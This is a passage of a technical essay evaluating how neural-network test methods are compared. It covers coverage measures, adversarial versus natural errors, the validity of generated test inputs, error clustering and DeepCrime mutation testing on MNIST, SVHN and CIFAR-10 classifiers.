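The choice between k-multisection coverage and distance-based surprise coverage would therefore depend on which kind of error was used to compare them. Xie and colleagues suggest that k-multisection coverage reflects the network's main range of behaviour, so replacing typical images with extreme ones makes a suite less varied by that measure. This would also explain many of the negative correlations Chen and colleagues found.

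The table gives only the direction of each response because Xie and colleagues divided each change in coverage by the range of changes for that measure. A rise of 0.01 percentage points can therefore look as steep as a rise of 10. Some of the rises may be too small to be useful. For example, with k = 1,000, ten errors can add at most one percentage point to k-multisection coverage.

The MNIST results on natural errors also rest on too few errors. The network was 99.1% accurate, so it got only about 90 of the 10,000 test images wrong, but a suite with 10% errors needs 100. The five repetitions must have used nearly the same errors, perhaps including some twice, so averaging their results removes little of the random variation.

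Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) used a similar design in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, but compared adversarial examples with poisoned data. They added a small white square to 600 of the 60,000 MNIST training images, which trained the network to classify any image with the square as a 7. The network was still 98.63% accurate on normal test images but only 10.38% accurate on images with the square, about what it would score by answering 7 every time. These failures have a known cause in the training data, though they are not natural errors.

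Usman and colleagues tested 14 settings of the common coverage measures. As they replaced up to 10% of 1,000 clean images with FGSM adversarial examples, coverage rose in ten settings. With poisoned images, it rose in only five settings, all among those ten: both settings of k-multisection coverage, boundary coverage, upper-boundary coverage and one setting of top-k neuron coverage. In four of the remaining five of those ten, coverage fell.

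Even where adversarial and poisoned images both raised coverage, the adversarial ones had a larger effect. With only clean images in the suite, hardly any test reached a boundary region. With 10% adversarial examples, an average of 0.34 tests reached each boundary region, compared with 0.03 for 10% poisoned images. The large FGSM step of 0.3 probably explains much of the difference. The two results also come from separately trained networks, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the kind of failure.

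A larger study offers some support for measures that do well on adversarial examples. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Can Coverage Criteria Guide Failure Discovery for Image Classifiers?*, tested 11 coverage measures on natural inputs, using six datasets and nine networks. They found that both kinds of surprise and the two boundary measures can help order tests so that natural errors appear early.

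This seems to contradict Xie and colleagues, who found that distance-based surprise coverage hardly responds to natural errors and that boundary coverage is erratic. But ordering individual inputs is easier than scoring a suite, so a measure can be good for choosing which images to label first and still be poor for comparing test suites. If 50 natural errors are about equally surprising, sorting by surprise will put them near the front together, but they will fall into one or two buckets and add almost no coverage.

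### A rebuttal from combinatorial testing

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, claim to have refuted Li and colleagues' finding about natural inputs. Their measure ignores the network's neurons and describes each image by four properties:

- which digit it shows;
- whether that digit contains a closed loop;
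- how much ink it has, on a scale of four levels;
- which of 25 regions it falls into when a separate network, an autoencoder, compresses it.

They then look at pairs of values, such as "a 7" together with "region 12". Each image has six such pairs. For two sets of images T and S, they measure the share of pairs in T that are missing from S:

|pairs in T but not in S| / |pairs in T|.

A network trained on upright digits was tested on rotated ones. An image in the table is "covered" if all six of its pairs occur among the upright images.

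| Rotation | Accuracy | Upright pairs missing from rotated images | Rotated pairs missing from upright images | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% | 21% | 9% |

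Cody and colleagues rely mainly on the third column, which rises steadily as accuracy falls. This is weak evidence, because anything that increases with the angle would show the same pattern. The direction is also odd for a test measure, because the network fails more often on test sets that cover *fewer* of the training pairs. The fourth column, which counts what is new in the test images, would be more useful to a tester, but it is 7% both at 15°, where the network is nearly always right, and at 75°, where the network is usually wrong. In early experiments, the correlation disappeared when Cody and colleagues left out the autoencoder region, since two of the other properties barely change when a digit is rotated.

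The last two columns are much better evidence. They compare images at the same angle, and the network is always less accurate on the uncovered ones, by 12 to 31 percentage points, so gaps in this kind of coverage predict errors. However, the first two properties come from the correct label, so a tester would have to label the images before using the measure to find the difficult ones. Rotated digits are also altered images, so errors on them are not strictly natural.

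Cody and colleagues consider the rebuttal valid because, they argue, measuring the data is equivalent to measuring a network's input layer. This is unconvincing because an input layer contains pixel values, whereas the properties they measure come from the labels, the average brightness and a second network. More importantly, Li and colleagues denied a correlation with structural coverage of the network under test, and success with a different measure cannot refute that. Cody and colleagues concede that the wider criticism may be true of DeepGauge's measures.

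They do show that the criticism does not apply to coverage in general. A small number of meaningful properties defines regions that natural images can fill, which avoids the sparseness Li and colleagues describe. Kim and colleagues mention a related measure, input domain coverage, which counts combinations of features that a generative network extracts from the inputs. They report that it correlates strongly with fault detection and treat it as a complement to neuron-based measures.

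### Why the causes might differ

The same measure may work differently for natural errors and adversarial examples because they arise in different ways. A network makes a natural error when an ordinary image happens to fall on the wrong side of a class boundary, for instance because the training data had too few similar images. An adversarial example comes from an attack that searches for the one direction in which many tiny effects add up.

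FGSM can change a classifier's score much more than random errors of the same size do. Suppose a linear classifier has 784 inputs whose weights all have the same size w. FGSM with a step of ε changes the score by 784εw, because the changes to the inputs all move the score in the same direction. If each input instead moves up or down at random by ε, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change is √784 × εw = 28εw. An image with a score of 100εw will keep its label in all but about one in 5,000 such random changes, but FGSM can flip the label with a step of about ε/8.

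A network like this could make very few natural errors and still have an adversarial example next to every image. Collecting more ordinary images might remove the natural errors but leave the network almost as sensitive to coordinated changes. Conversely, the bank's crossed sevens would cause natural errors that an attack limited to small changes cannot reach. A badly placed border, however, can cause both kinds of failure.

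### Features that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed a different cause in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that images contain faint patterns that help to predict the right class, although people don't notice them. A network trained only for accuracy will use these patterns, and an attack can fool it by changing the image slightly to reverse them.

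For two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if, on average over the data,

y · f(x) > 0.

The feature is robustly useful if the average remains positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each image:

min over δ of y · f(x + δ) > 0, on average.

A useful feature that fails the second condition is a non-robust feature.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10. They took each training image, chose a target class at random, and altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then gave it that class as its label. A picture of a dog might still look like a dog but carry the label "ship", so to a person most of the new training set looked mislabelled. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones. It was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

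In a stricter version, every image of a class received the same wrong label, so all dogs were labeled as the next class on the list. A network that learned the visible shapes would then get almost every normal test image wrong, but the new network got 43.7% right. It must have learned from the small changes, so they contained patterns that also occur in normal images of the target class.

They also tried to remove the non-robust features from a training set, using the internal outputs of an adversarially trained network. A network trained on the resulting set without adversarial training was fairly accurate and resisted attacks much better than usual. The vulnerability therefore depends at least partly on the data.

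### The replies

In one of several replies published by the online journal *Distill* in 2019, Nakkiran designed an attack whose adversarial examples do not fool other networks. When he relabelled these examples in the same way, a network trained on them learned almost nothing that helped with normal images. He also constructed a case where adversarial examples arise even though the data contain no useful non-robust features. He concluded that some adversarial examples are just bugs. Ilyas and colleagues agreed, but replied that their thesis only required some adversarial examples to be features.

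Two other replies questioned how to interpret the main experiment. Goh found that some visible features leak into the version with random labels, which could explain part of that version's accuracy but not the stricter version's. Wallace showed that a network can learn much from another network's mistakes on unaltered images. Part of the result may therefore come from one network copying what another has learned.

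Gilmer and Hendrycks regard small adversarial changes as one narrow case of a larger problem, that networks fail when their inputs differ from the training data. Training on adversarial examples can make a network more resistant to noise but worse in fog or at low contrast. Ranking networks by their resistance to attack could therefore lead to the wrong choice for driving in fog.

Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Ang Li, Yifei Wang and colleagues (2023) found that non-robust features are much less useful when networks learn in other ways, such as by reconstructing hidden parts of an image. They argue that these features are closer to shortcuts than to real properties of the classes. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) attribute adversarial examples to networks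 storing more features than they have neurons. This makes the features overlap, and an attack can combine many small overlaps into a large effect. Their experiments with small networks support this explanation, since changing the amount of overlap changed the robustness and vice versa, but the evidence for larger networks is weaker.

### What this means for the proxy

If most adversarial examples arise from non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, then a high count largely reflects how much a network relies on those features. The network may have been trained properly, with no mislabelled images or missing data to discover. If one generator finds 500 adversarial examples and another finds 900, both may be exploiting this same reliance, the second more efficiently. The count would then be a poor guide to which generator finds more faults of other kinds.

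"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" uses "bugs" to mean accidents of training unrelated to the patterns in the data. The title does not imply that adversarial examples are harmless or that testers should ignore them. A malware detector that relies on a useful but easily altered feature still fails its users when a criminal alters that feature.

Under their view, adversarial examples can still be related to natural errors. Suppose that most of the sevens in a training set came from one scanner, which leaves a faint pattern on every page. The pattern helps to predict a 7 on that data, and a small change can add or remove it, so it is a non-robust feature. When the bank buys a new scanner, the network will misread some ordinary sevens. An attack that removes the pattern would expose the same weakness beforehand. How often this happens is an empirical question that the relabelling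 experiments cannot answer, because they do not compare test generators or coverage measures. In 2025, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* still listed the correlation between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open challenge.

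## Whether the generated inputs are valid tests

A crossed 7 is a fair test for a bank's digit reader because people can see that it is a 7. A digit hidden behind a black patch may not be a fair test, and a 3 redrawn until it looks like an 8 is not one. Attacks that change an image only slightly rarely produce such cases, but many test generators darken pictures, cover parts of them, add fog or draw entirely new ones. The network's answer may then be counted as wrong even though it is not a mistake.

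Let y(x) be the right label for the original image x, y(x′) the right label for the changed image x′, and F̂(x′) the network's answer. Most generators report a failure when

F̂(x′) ≠ y(x).

The failure is real only if x′ has a right label at all and

F̂(x′) ≠ y(x′),

which is the aim that Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, set for their generator. The two conditions are equivalent only as long as the image keeps its label.

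### Invalid inputs and changed labels

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines a valid input as one to which a human expert can confidently assign one of the task's labels. For an animal classifier, a photograph of a car is invalid, but an obviously edited photograph of a dog is valid because inputs need not be realistic. Many ordinary programs reject invalid inputs with an error message, but a classifier returns one of its labels for any image of the right size. If a ten-class network chose labels at random for unrecognisable digits, its label would differ from the seed's nine times in ten, and the generator would report each difference as a failure.

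A different mistake occurs when changing an input also changes its correct label. If a generator closes the open side of a 3 until people read it as an 8, an accurate network will classify it as an 8, and the generator will wrongly record a failure. If the network still classifies it as a 3, the generator will record a pass even though the network is wrong.

Search-based generators may even steer towards such images. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola et al., 2024) guides its search by the network's confidence in the expected label minus its highest confidence in any other label. This difference falls when the network misclassifies a 3, but also when the 3 turns into an 8.

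Either problem can reverse a comparison. Suppose generator A reports 1,000 failures, of which 40% are invalid, and generator B reports 700, of which 5% are invalid. A has found 600 valid failures and B 665, so B is ahead despite reporting fewer. Now suppose that for 5% of A's valid inputs and 20% of B's, the correct label has changed to the one the network gave. That leaves A with 570 real failures and B with 532, so a tester who checked only whether the images were recognisable would have wrongly chosen B.

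Maryam and colleagues found a reversal of this kind on the SVHN house numbers. They compared three kinds of image-generating network, each starting from 100 seeds, and asked two people to label every image that the classifier got wrong. With the larger of two step sizes, the results were:

| Image generator | Reported failures | Both people found valid | Valid and kept its label |
|---|---|---|---|
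| Diffusion model | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| Generative adversarial network | 83 | 30 | 15 |
| Variational autoencoder | 66 | 26 | 8 |

The diffusion model had the most reported failures but the fewest real ones. On CIFAR-10, with the same step size, it came first on all three counts, so the raw count is not always misleading. But there was no way to tell whether it was misleading without asking people.

Other evidence suggests that unrealistic images raise the failure rate. In *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, Speth, Jasper and colleagues generate images of traffic signs from short lists of random numbers. The failure rate rose when they drew the numbers from a distribution that allows more extreme values. They attribute the rise to extreme values producing unrealistic images. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025)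 likewise found an association between more failures and less natural inputs.

### Comparing tests with the training data

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, built an automatic validator using a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. They trained it on the same images as the classifier, so it rebuilds familiar kinds of image well and unfamiliar ones badly. The validator rejects an image if its reconstruction score falls below a threshold. For MNIST, they chose the threshold that best separated handwritten digits from pictures of clothing.

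They applied the validator to three generators on four MNIST and four SVHN networks. It rejected 42% of the tests on average, but the share varied widely. When DeepXplore covered part of a digit with a patch, the validator rejected over 90% of the results on every MNIST network. When DeepXplore altered small scattered squares instead, it rejected under 1%. It rejected every test from DeepConcolic, a generator based on symbolic reasoning.

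Coverage measures did not separate the valid tests from the invalid ones. On a network with 52 neurons, 100 valid and 100 invalid tests from DeepXplore differed in neuron coverage by one neuron. The same was true of 100 valid and 100 invalid tests from DLFuzz, which adds noise to the seed. DeepXplore's valid tests covered 69.2% of the neurons, and adding its invalid tests raised coverage to 80.8%. Some of that rise would have come from doubling the number of tests, but a tester who keeps any test that raises coverage would have kept invalid tests too.

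Across all networks, generators and four coverage measures, the invalid tests covered at least as much as the valid ones in 72% of cases. DeepConcolic inflates this figure because it had no valid tests, so its invalid ones always covered at least as much. Without DeepConcolic, the share is about 59%, still far too high for coverage to serve as a check on validity.

The 42% depends heavily on the validator. Dola and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different generative model, PixelCNN++, which rejected every DLFuzz test on MNIST. The autoencoder had rejected between 36% and 46% of them on three of the networks and under 1% on the fourth. Both validators had error rates below 1.5% when telling digits from clothing, but that task is easy, and success at it evidently does not show how well a validator works on altered digits.

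### What people made of the same kinds of image

Riccio and Tonella asked 220 people to judge images from five generators: DeepXplore; DLFuzz; SINVAD and Feature Perturbations, which use image-generating networks; and DeepJanus, which redraws digits as curves. Each generator produced 100 failures for the digit 5 on MNIST and another 100 on SVHN. Two people looked at each image and either chose a digit or answered that there was none. Riccio and Tonella discarded the images on which the two disagreed about validity.

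| Dataset and generator | Accepted by Dola and colleagues' validator | Valid according to people | Valid inputs that kept their label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DeepXplore | 35% | 81% | 92% |
| MNIST, DLFuzz | 37% | 100% | 99% |
| MNIST, SINVAD | 97% | 100% | 58% |
| MNIST, Feature Perturbations | 90% | 99% | 54% |
| MNIST, DeepJanus | 97% | 100% | 93% |
| SVHN, DeepXplore | 51% | 77% | 79% |
| SVHN, DLFuzz | 100% | 96% | 50% |
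| SVHN, SINVAD | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| SVHN, Feature Perturbations | 99% | 81% | 46% |
| SVHN, DeepJanus | 0% | 61% | 9% |

Multiplying the last two columns roughly estimates the share of reported failures that were real. On SVHN, this is 61% for DeepXplore, 48% for DLFuzz, 37% for Feature Perturbations, 8% for SINVAD and 5% for DeepJanus. DeepXplore ranks fourth by validity alone but first after accounting for changed labels.

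In *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo argue that carefully crafted adversarial noise is unlikely to occur in practice, and that testers should search among realistic images instead. In their own study with more than 500 people, the images from their method, SINVAD, looked realistic, but people also tended to see two classes in them at once. This complicates their argument, because an image halfway between a 5 and a 6 may look natural and still have no clear right answer. For the same reason, automatic naturalness scores like those Harel-Canada and colleagues used cannot establish that a failure is real.

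Riccio and Tonella report that the two automatic validators they tried agreed with people 78% of the time on average, which they call a good match. But people found about 90% of the images valid, so a validator that accepted every image would have agreed with them more often.

The errors were worst for DeepXplore on MNIST. People agreed about the validity of 93 of its images. Dola and colleagues' validator accepted 28 of these, including all 18 that people could not recognise, and rejected 65 that people could. DeepXplore often brightens the background, which is always black in the training images, so the validator rejects digits that people can read. It probably accepts some almost uniform pictures because they are easy to reconstruct. On ImageNet, by contrast, the validators accepted every image, including the few that people found meaningless.

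The 42% is therefore better understood as the share of tests that differ noticeably from the training data than as the share that are useless.

### Newer validators

More recent validators do better, mostly because they involve people. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, compare each changed image with its original using 13 similarity measures and train a small classifier on the results. When the classifier's prediction is uncertain, a person judges the pair, and the classifier is trained further on that answer.

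The method was tested on photographs of South Korean power equipment that a company had altered to show fog, rain and snow. Only 54.2% of the altered images were valid. Some showed such dense snow that even an expert could not have seen a defect. People had to label 19.5% of the images to reach 96% accuracy and 43% to reach 99%.

For altered CIFAR-10 images, people had to label 48.8% to reach 96% accuracy and 82.1% to reach 99%. These accuracies include the human-labelled images, which count as correct by design. At 96%, all the errors are therefore in the remaining 51.2%, where the classifier is wrong nearly 8% of the time. The estimate that 80.7% of the CIFAR-10 images are valid may also be too low, because the labellers saw each image for at most a fifth of a second.

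Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, first screened their images automatically by the network's confidence and by similarity to the starting image. People then judged 25 of the remaining images for each generator setting. Depending on the setting, they accepted 44–80% of the images on MNIST, 52–68% on CIFAR-10, and 88–100% on Fashion-MNIST. These samples are too small to compare settings reliably, but they show that the screening let many invalid tests through on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

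An automatic check can also favour the generator by passing invalid inputs. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) starts from a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly", uses a language model to add unusual details, and has an image generator draw the result. An object detector then checks that the image contains a dragonfly. The detector's results matched people's judgements on 521 of 699 images. It wrongly rejected 99 and wrongly passed 79, so at least 13% of the images it passed lacked the object.

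The share may be higher among the finished tests. From the images that pass, the method keeps the one on which another network does worst, and an image without a dragonfly is a strong candidate. If ten images pass and each has a 13% chance of lacking the object, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 75%.

Any generator that searches for failures tends to pick out inputs that its validator misjudges. The validator's error rate can therefore be much higher among the reported failures than on a random sample of candidates.

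### In defence of small changes

These problems are mostly an argument for small-budget adversarial examples. In Riccio and Tonella's study, DLFuzz, which adds slight noise, had the best validity results, with at least 96% of its images valid on each of the three datasets. It also preserved the label of 99% of the valid images on MNIST and 95% on ImageNet, but only 50% on SVHN. That is a serious exception, though SVHN's house numbers are small, blurred and often have other digits beside them, so people may misread some even without the noise. DLFuzz also lets its changes accumulate, so an attack with a fixed small budget would probably preserve more labels.

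By contrast, *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) drops the limit on distance so that its generator can add fog, rain and motion blur. It counts a changed image as a corner case whenever the network misclassifies it. These changes are more relevant to driving than PGD's, but without the limit, the assumption that the original label is still correct needs separate evidence. That assumption failed badly for the power-equipment images, although a different tool added the weather to them.

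A small budget is therefore a reasonable way to avoid most validity problems, though it can prevent a method from finding failures like those on crossed sevens.

The training data are also the wrong standard for some purposes. An attacker can put a sticker on a road sign even if no training image had one. If drivers can still read the sign but the network cannot, the network has failed. Riccio and Tonella therefore consider generators that alter pixels more relevant to security testing than to functional testing. Even in security testing, the altered input must keep its original label. If an attacker's edits stop malware from running, getting it past the detector does not reveal a meaningful failure.

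Validators based on training data could hide the faults that testers most want to find. A validator trained on the bank's uncrossed sevens may reject crossed sevens as invalid, and the tester would then not learn that the digit reader misreads them.

### Checking a comparison

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* notes that many studies print example images to show that their inputs look natural. A few chosen examples can't be used to correct a generator's failure count, but a random sample of its reported failures can, provided that people label the images without knowing which generator made them.

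Assessors need only be asked which digit an image shows, if any. *XMutant* (2025) uses the answers to determine both validity and label preservation. Including some unaltered seeds helps, because it shows how often people misread the original images. Researchers should also report disagreements instead of silently dropping them. On SVHN, Riccio and Tonella's assessors disagreed about the validity of roughly a quarter to a third of each generator's images.

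The sample has to be large enough to show which method is ahead. In the invented example, where 60% of A's 1,000 failures and 95% of B's 700 are valid, a sample of 100 from each would give estimates of about 600 ± 49 valid failures for A and 665 ± 15 for B (one standard error). The difference of 65 is about 1.3 standard errors, too little to be confident that B is ahead. With 400 from each, the difference would be at least 2.5 standard errors.

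Researchers can then give three numbers for each generator: the number of reported failures, the estimated number of those that are valid, and the estimated number on which the network's answer differs from the label people gave. The last number should decide the ranking because only it counts real failures. Comparing it with the other two shows how much the correction changed the count.

If an automatic validator does the filtering, its error rates can decide the result. Suppose it accepts 90% of valid inputs and wrongly accepts 20% of invalid ones. It would pass

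- for A, 0.9 × 600 + 0.2 × 400 = 620 failures;
- for B, 0.9 × 665 + 0.2 × 35 ≈ 606 failures.

A would rank first after filtering, although B has more valid failures. With known error rates, this is easy to correct. If the validator accepts a share s of valid inputs, a share f of invalid ones and a share q of all the inputs it sees, the true share of valid inputs is

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

For A, this gives (0.62 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.6, as it should.

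The correction requires s and f separately, not just an overall accuracy. It also requires them for each generator, because an error rate measured on one generator's output can be badly wrong for another's. On MNIST, SelfOracle, the other validator in Riccio and Tonella's study, agreed with people on all of DLFuzz's images but on only 16% of DeepXplore's.

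## Error clusters, planted faults and real faults as alternatives

Discarding invalid tests and tests whose correct label has changed leaves only real failures, but a thousand of them may come from one fault. Researchers who want a count closer to the number of faults can group similar failures, plant faults in a network, or collect real mistakes developers have made.

### Grouping similar errors

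Aghababaeyan and colleagues, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, estimate how many faults lie behind a network's natural errors. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Run the trained network on its training and test images, and keep every image that it gets wrong.
2. Describe each of these images by 512 features taken from VGG-16, which here serves only to describe images, and add the true class and the predicted class.
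3. Compress the 514 numbers with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
4. Run HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups of points and treats isolated points as noise.
5. Discard the noise and count each remaining cluster as one fault.

A test suite's score is the number of clusters that contain at least one of its errors. Suppose the bank's digit reader mistakes 60 crossed sevens for fours and five slanted threes for eights. A good clustering would group these errors into two faults, whereas counting failures would give 65.

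The six networks they studied had between 85 and 187 clusters each. These networks were not very accurate. The two for MNIST got only 84.5% and 87.85% of the test images right, so each made over 1,200 errors. More accurate networks, such as those Pei and colleagues tested, would have given this method far fewer errors to cluster.

To check that the errors in a cluster share a cause, Aghababaeyan and colleagues added 85% of the cluster's images to the original training data, retrained the network, and tested it on the other 15%. The original network had misclassified every image in the clusters. They did this for the ten largest clusters on each of two CIFAR-10 networks, using five random splits for each cluster. The first network's accuracy averaged 66.64% on the held-out images and 27.74% on the other clusters. For the second, ResNet-20, the figures were 69% and 29.8%.

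A gap of nearly 40 percentage points is good evidence that the images in a cluster have something in common for the network, but weaker evidence that each cluster is a separate fault. The first network had 187 clusters, and the 27.74% is an average over the other 186, so it would not reveal two clusters with the same cause. If retraining on one cluster had also raised a neighbouring cluster to 67% and left the remaining 185 at 27.5%, the average would still have been 27.7%.

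The 27.74% itself may have little to do with repairing related faults. A retrained network will probably correct some of its old errors whichever images are added to the training data, and retraining on the original data alone would have shown how many.

### Diversity, coverage and the number of clusters

Aghababaeyan and colleagues then asked which properties of a test suite go with reaching many clusters. The most successful was geometric diversity. If V is a matrix with one row of VGG-16 features per image, it is

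G = det(V Vᵀ),

the squared volume of the box whose edges are the rows. Two images with the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) give G = 1. Replacing the second with (0.9, 0.1), which is almost the same as the first, gives only 0.01.

For each network, they drew 60 random suites at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and calculated Spearman correlations with the number of clusters reached. The ranges below cover all five sizes.

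| Dataset and network | Geometric diversity | Top-k neuron coverage | k-multisection coverage | Boundary coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 12 layers | 0.25 to 0.32 | 0.00 to 0.36 | −0.04 to 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.26 to 0.37 | 0.13 to 0.30 | −0.13 to 0.19 | −0.22 to 0.31 |
| MNIST, LeNet-1 | 0.28 to 0.39 | 0.02 to 0.19 | −0.03 to 0.22 | −0.30 to 0.32 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-4 | 0.26 to 0.32 | 0.06 to 0.22 | 0.18 to 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.25 |

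Most of the correlations for coverage measures were not statistically significant. The most consistent exception was top-k neuron coverage on CIFAR-10, with correlations of 0.36, 0.28 and 0.27 for suites of 200, 300 and 400 images, but only 0.15 for suites of 100 and zero for suites of 1,000. Seven coverage measures, five suite sizes and four networks make 140 correlations, of which about seven would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. On LeNet-1, boundary coverage had a significant correlation of −0.30 for suites of 100 and of +0.32 for suites of 200, so any single correlation is weak evidence.

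Geometric diversity had a correlation of at least 0.25 in all 20 combinations, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the relationship is weak. With a correlation of 0.3 and roughly normal data, the more diverse of two suites reaches more clusters about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if diversity and clusters reached were unrelated.

Even this relationship may come partly from the method, because the same VGG-16 features define both the diversity and the clusters. A suite whose images are far apart in those features will tend to reach more of the clusters built from them. The coverage measures had no such advantage, since they use the neurons of the network under test. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked for one version of this problem on two networks by clustering the entire test set, including correctly classified images. Suites that reached more of these clusters did not reach more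 error clusters. That is reassuring, but clustering the errors again with features from an unrelated network would be a more direct check.

Cluster counts also add little to failure counts when suites are small. LeNet-5 misclassifies about 12% of the MNIST test images, so a suite of 100 contains about 12 errors. If the 85 clusters were equally large, those errors would fall into about 11 clusters, so the two counts would be nearly the same. In a suite of 1,000, about 120 errors would fall into 65 clusters, and the counts would clearly differ.

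### How much depends on the features

VGG-16 learned its features from photographs, so on handwritten digits they may reflect stroke thickness more than the cause of the network's errors. Adding the predicted class to the features can also split one fault across clusters. If the bank's reader misclassifies some crossed sevens as fours and others as twos, the errors may form two clusters even though a single gap in the training data caused them all.

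De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella (2025), in *TOPOMAP*, clustered all the inputs in six datasets, including those the networks handled correctly. They tried many combinations of features and algorithms, and judged each by how well a separate network could tell the resulting clusters apart. The best combination varied by dataset, and gave 90 clusters for MNIST but 40 for CIFAR-10. These judgments did not consistently agree with standard scores of cluster quality, such as the Silhouette score, which compares distances within clusters to distances between them. Aghababaeyan and colleagues had chosen their settings using the Silhouette score, one other score and some visual inspection, so their totals of 85 to 187 reflect those choices as well as the networks.

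Discarding the noise is a more serious problem for a tester. Between 3% and 9% of each network's test errors belonged to no cluster and were discarded. If a fault causes only two or three errors in the test set, they will probably be among those discarded and the fault won't be counted, although finding rare faults is a large part of why people want test generators.

Anyone using clusters to compare generators should at least pool the failures from all the generators and cluster them once. If each generator's failures were clustered separately, the cluster boundaries would differ, so the cluster counts would not be comparable.

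### Planting faults before training

With a planted fault, the tester knows what is wrong without having to infer it from the failures. *DeepMutation* (2018) describes an early set of mutants for neural networks, some made by changing the training data or training program and others by changing the trained network directly. It leaves the question of how closely these mutants resemble human mistakes to later work.

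DeepCrime, a tool from 2021, bases its mutants on human mistakes. Most of its operators, the rules for making mutants, come from a taxonomy of faults by Humbatova and colleagues. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues, 2024) reports that the taxonomy draws on 1,059 Stack Overflow posts and GitHub issues and on interviews with 20 developers. Another 21 developers checked it in a survey. The taxonomy has 92 types of fault in five broad categories. *DeepMetis* (2021) notes that DeepCrime's designers added further issues from two earlier studies, proposed 35 operators and implemented 24.

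Some operators change the training data. They give a share of the images wrong labels, delete some images, add noise, or copy images of one class into another. Others change the training process, for instance by lowering the learning rate or replacing the loss function. Still others change the network's design by removing an activation function. DeepCrime then retrains the network with the change in place. If an operator has an adjustable strength, such as the share of wrong labels, the tool searches for a value at which tests can kill the mutant, but not trivially.

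In ordinary software, one different result is enough to kill a mutant. That rule fails here because training is partly random. Two networks trained on identical data from different starting weights already disagree on some images, so a tester could "kill" a copy with nothing wrong with it. DeepCrime therefore uses a statistical rule. The tester trains both the original and the mutant several times, 20 times each in De Vita and colleagues' experiments, and measures the accuracy of every copy on the test suite. The suite kills the mutant if the difference is statistically significant and also large enough compared with the random variation, as measured by

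d = (mean accuracy of the originals − mean accuracy of the mutants) / standard deviation.

Suppose the originals average 98.6% accuracy and the mutants 98.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points in both groups. Then d = 1, which counts as large, and with 20 copies of each the suite kills the mutant. If the suite were made five times as large by adding images on which the two groups are equally accurate, the difference would shrink to 0.04 points. If the standard deviation stayed the same, d would be 0.2 and the mutant would survive.

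A larger test suite can therefore kill fewer mutants, which cannot happen with ordinary programs. De Vita and colleagues mention the same dilution. Comparing suites by the mutants they kill requires suites of equal size, and small differences, such as 46 kills against 44 in Kim and colleagues' experiment, need particular caution.

The 24 operators also leave out some plausible faults. One removes images at random and another removes images from small classes, but none removes images of a particular style within a class, as happened to the bank's crossed sevens.

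### Where the mutants fail

De Vita and colleagues used DeepCrime's mutants to test whether a fault causes errors across the whole input space or only in parts of it. Their tool, TopoMap, divides the inputs into clusters without using the network. For each mutant, they call an image a contributor if the 20 mutant copies get it wrong more often than the 20 originals do. They then combine clusters, starting with the one with the highest share of contributors, until the combined images are enough to kill the mutant.

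On average, 9.25% of the test inputs were enough. Random selections of the same size killed the mutant about 65% of the time. The next table shows some of the results for MNIST, where the chosen regions held only 2–3% of the test images.

| Planted fault | Contributors in the chosen region | Contributors among random images | Random selections that killed the mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes overlap | 97.2% | 13.0% | 100% |
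| Wrong labels | 33.2% | 4.3% | 37% |
| Missing training images | 31.8% | 10.6% | 58% |
| Different weight initialisation | 53.4% | 44.4% | 63% |
| Missing activation function | 30.4% | 26.1% | 43% |

The faults in the training data caused failures concentrated in a few places, while the changes to the initial weights and the activation function caused them almost everywhere.

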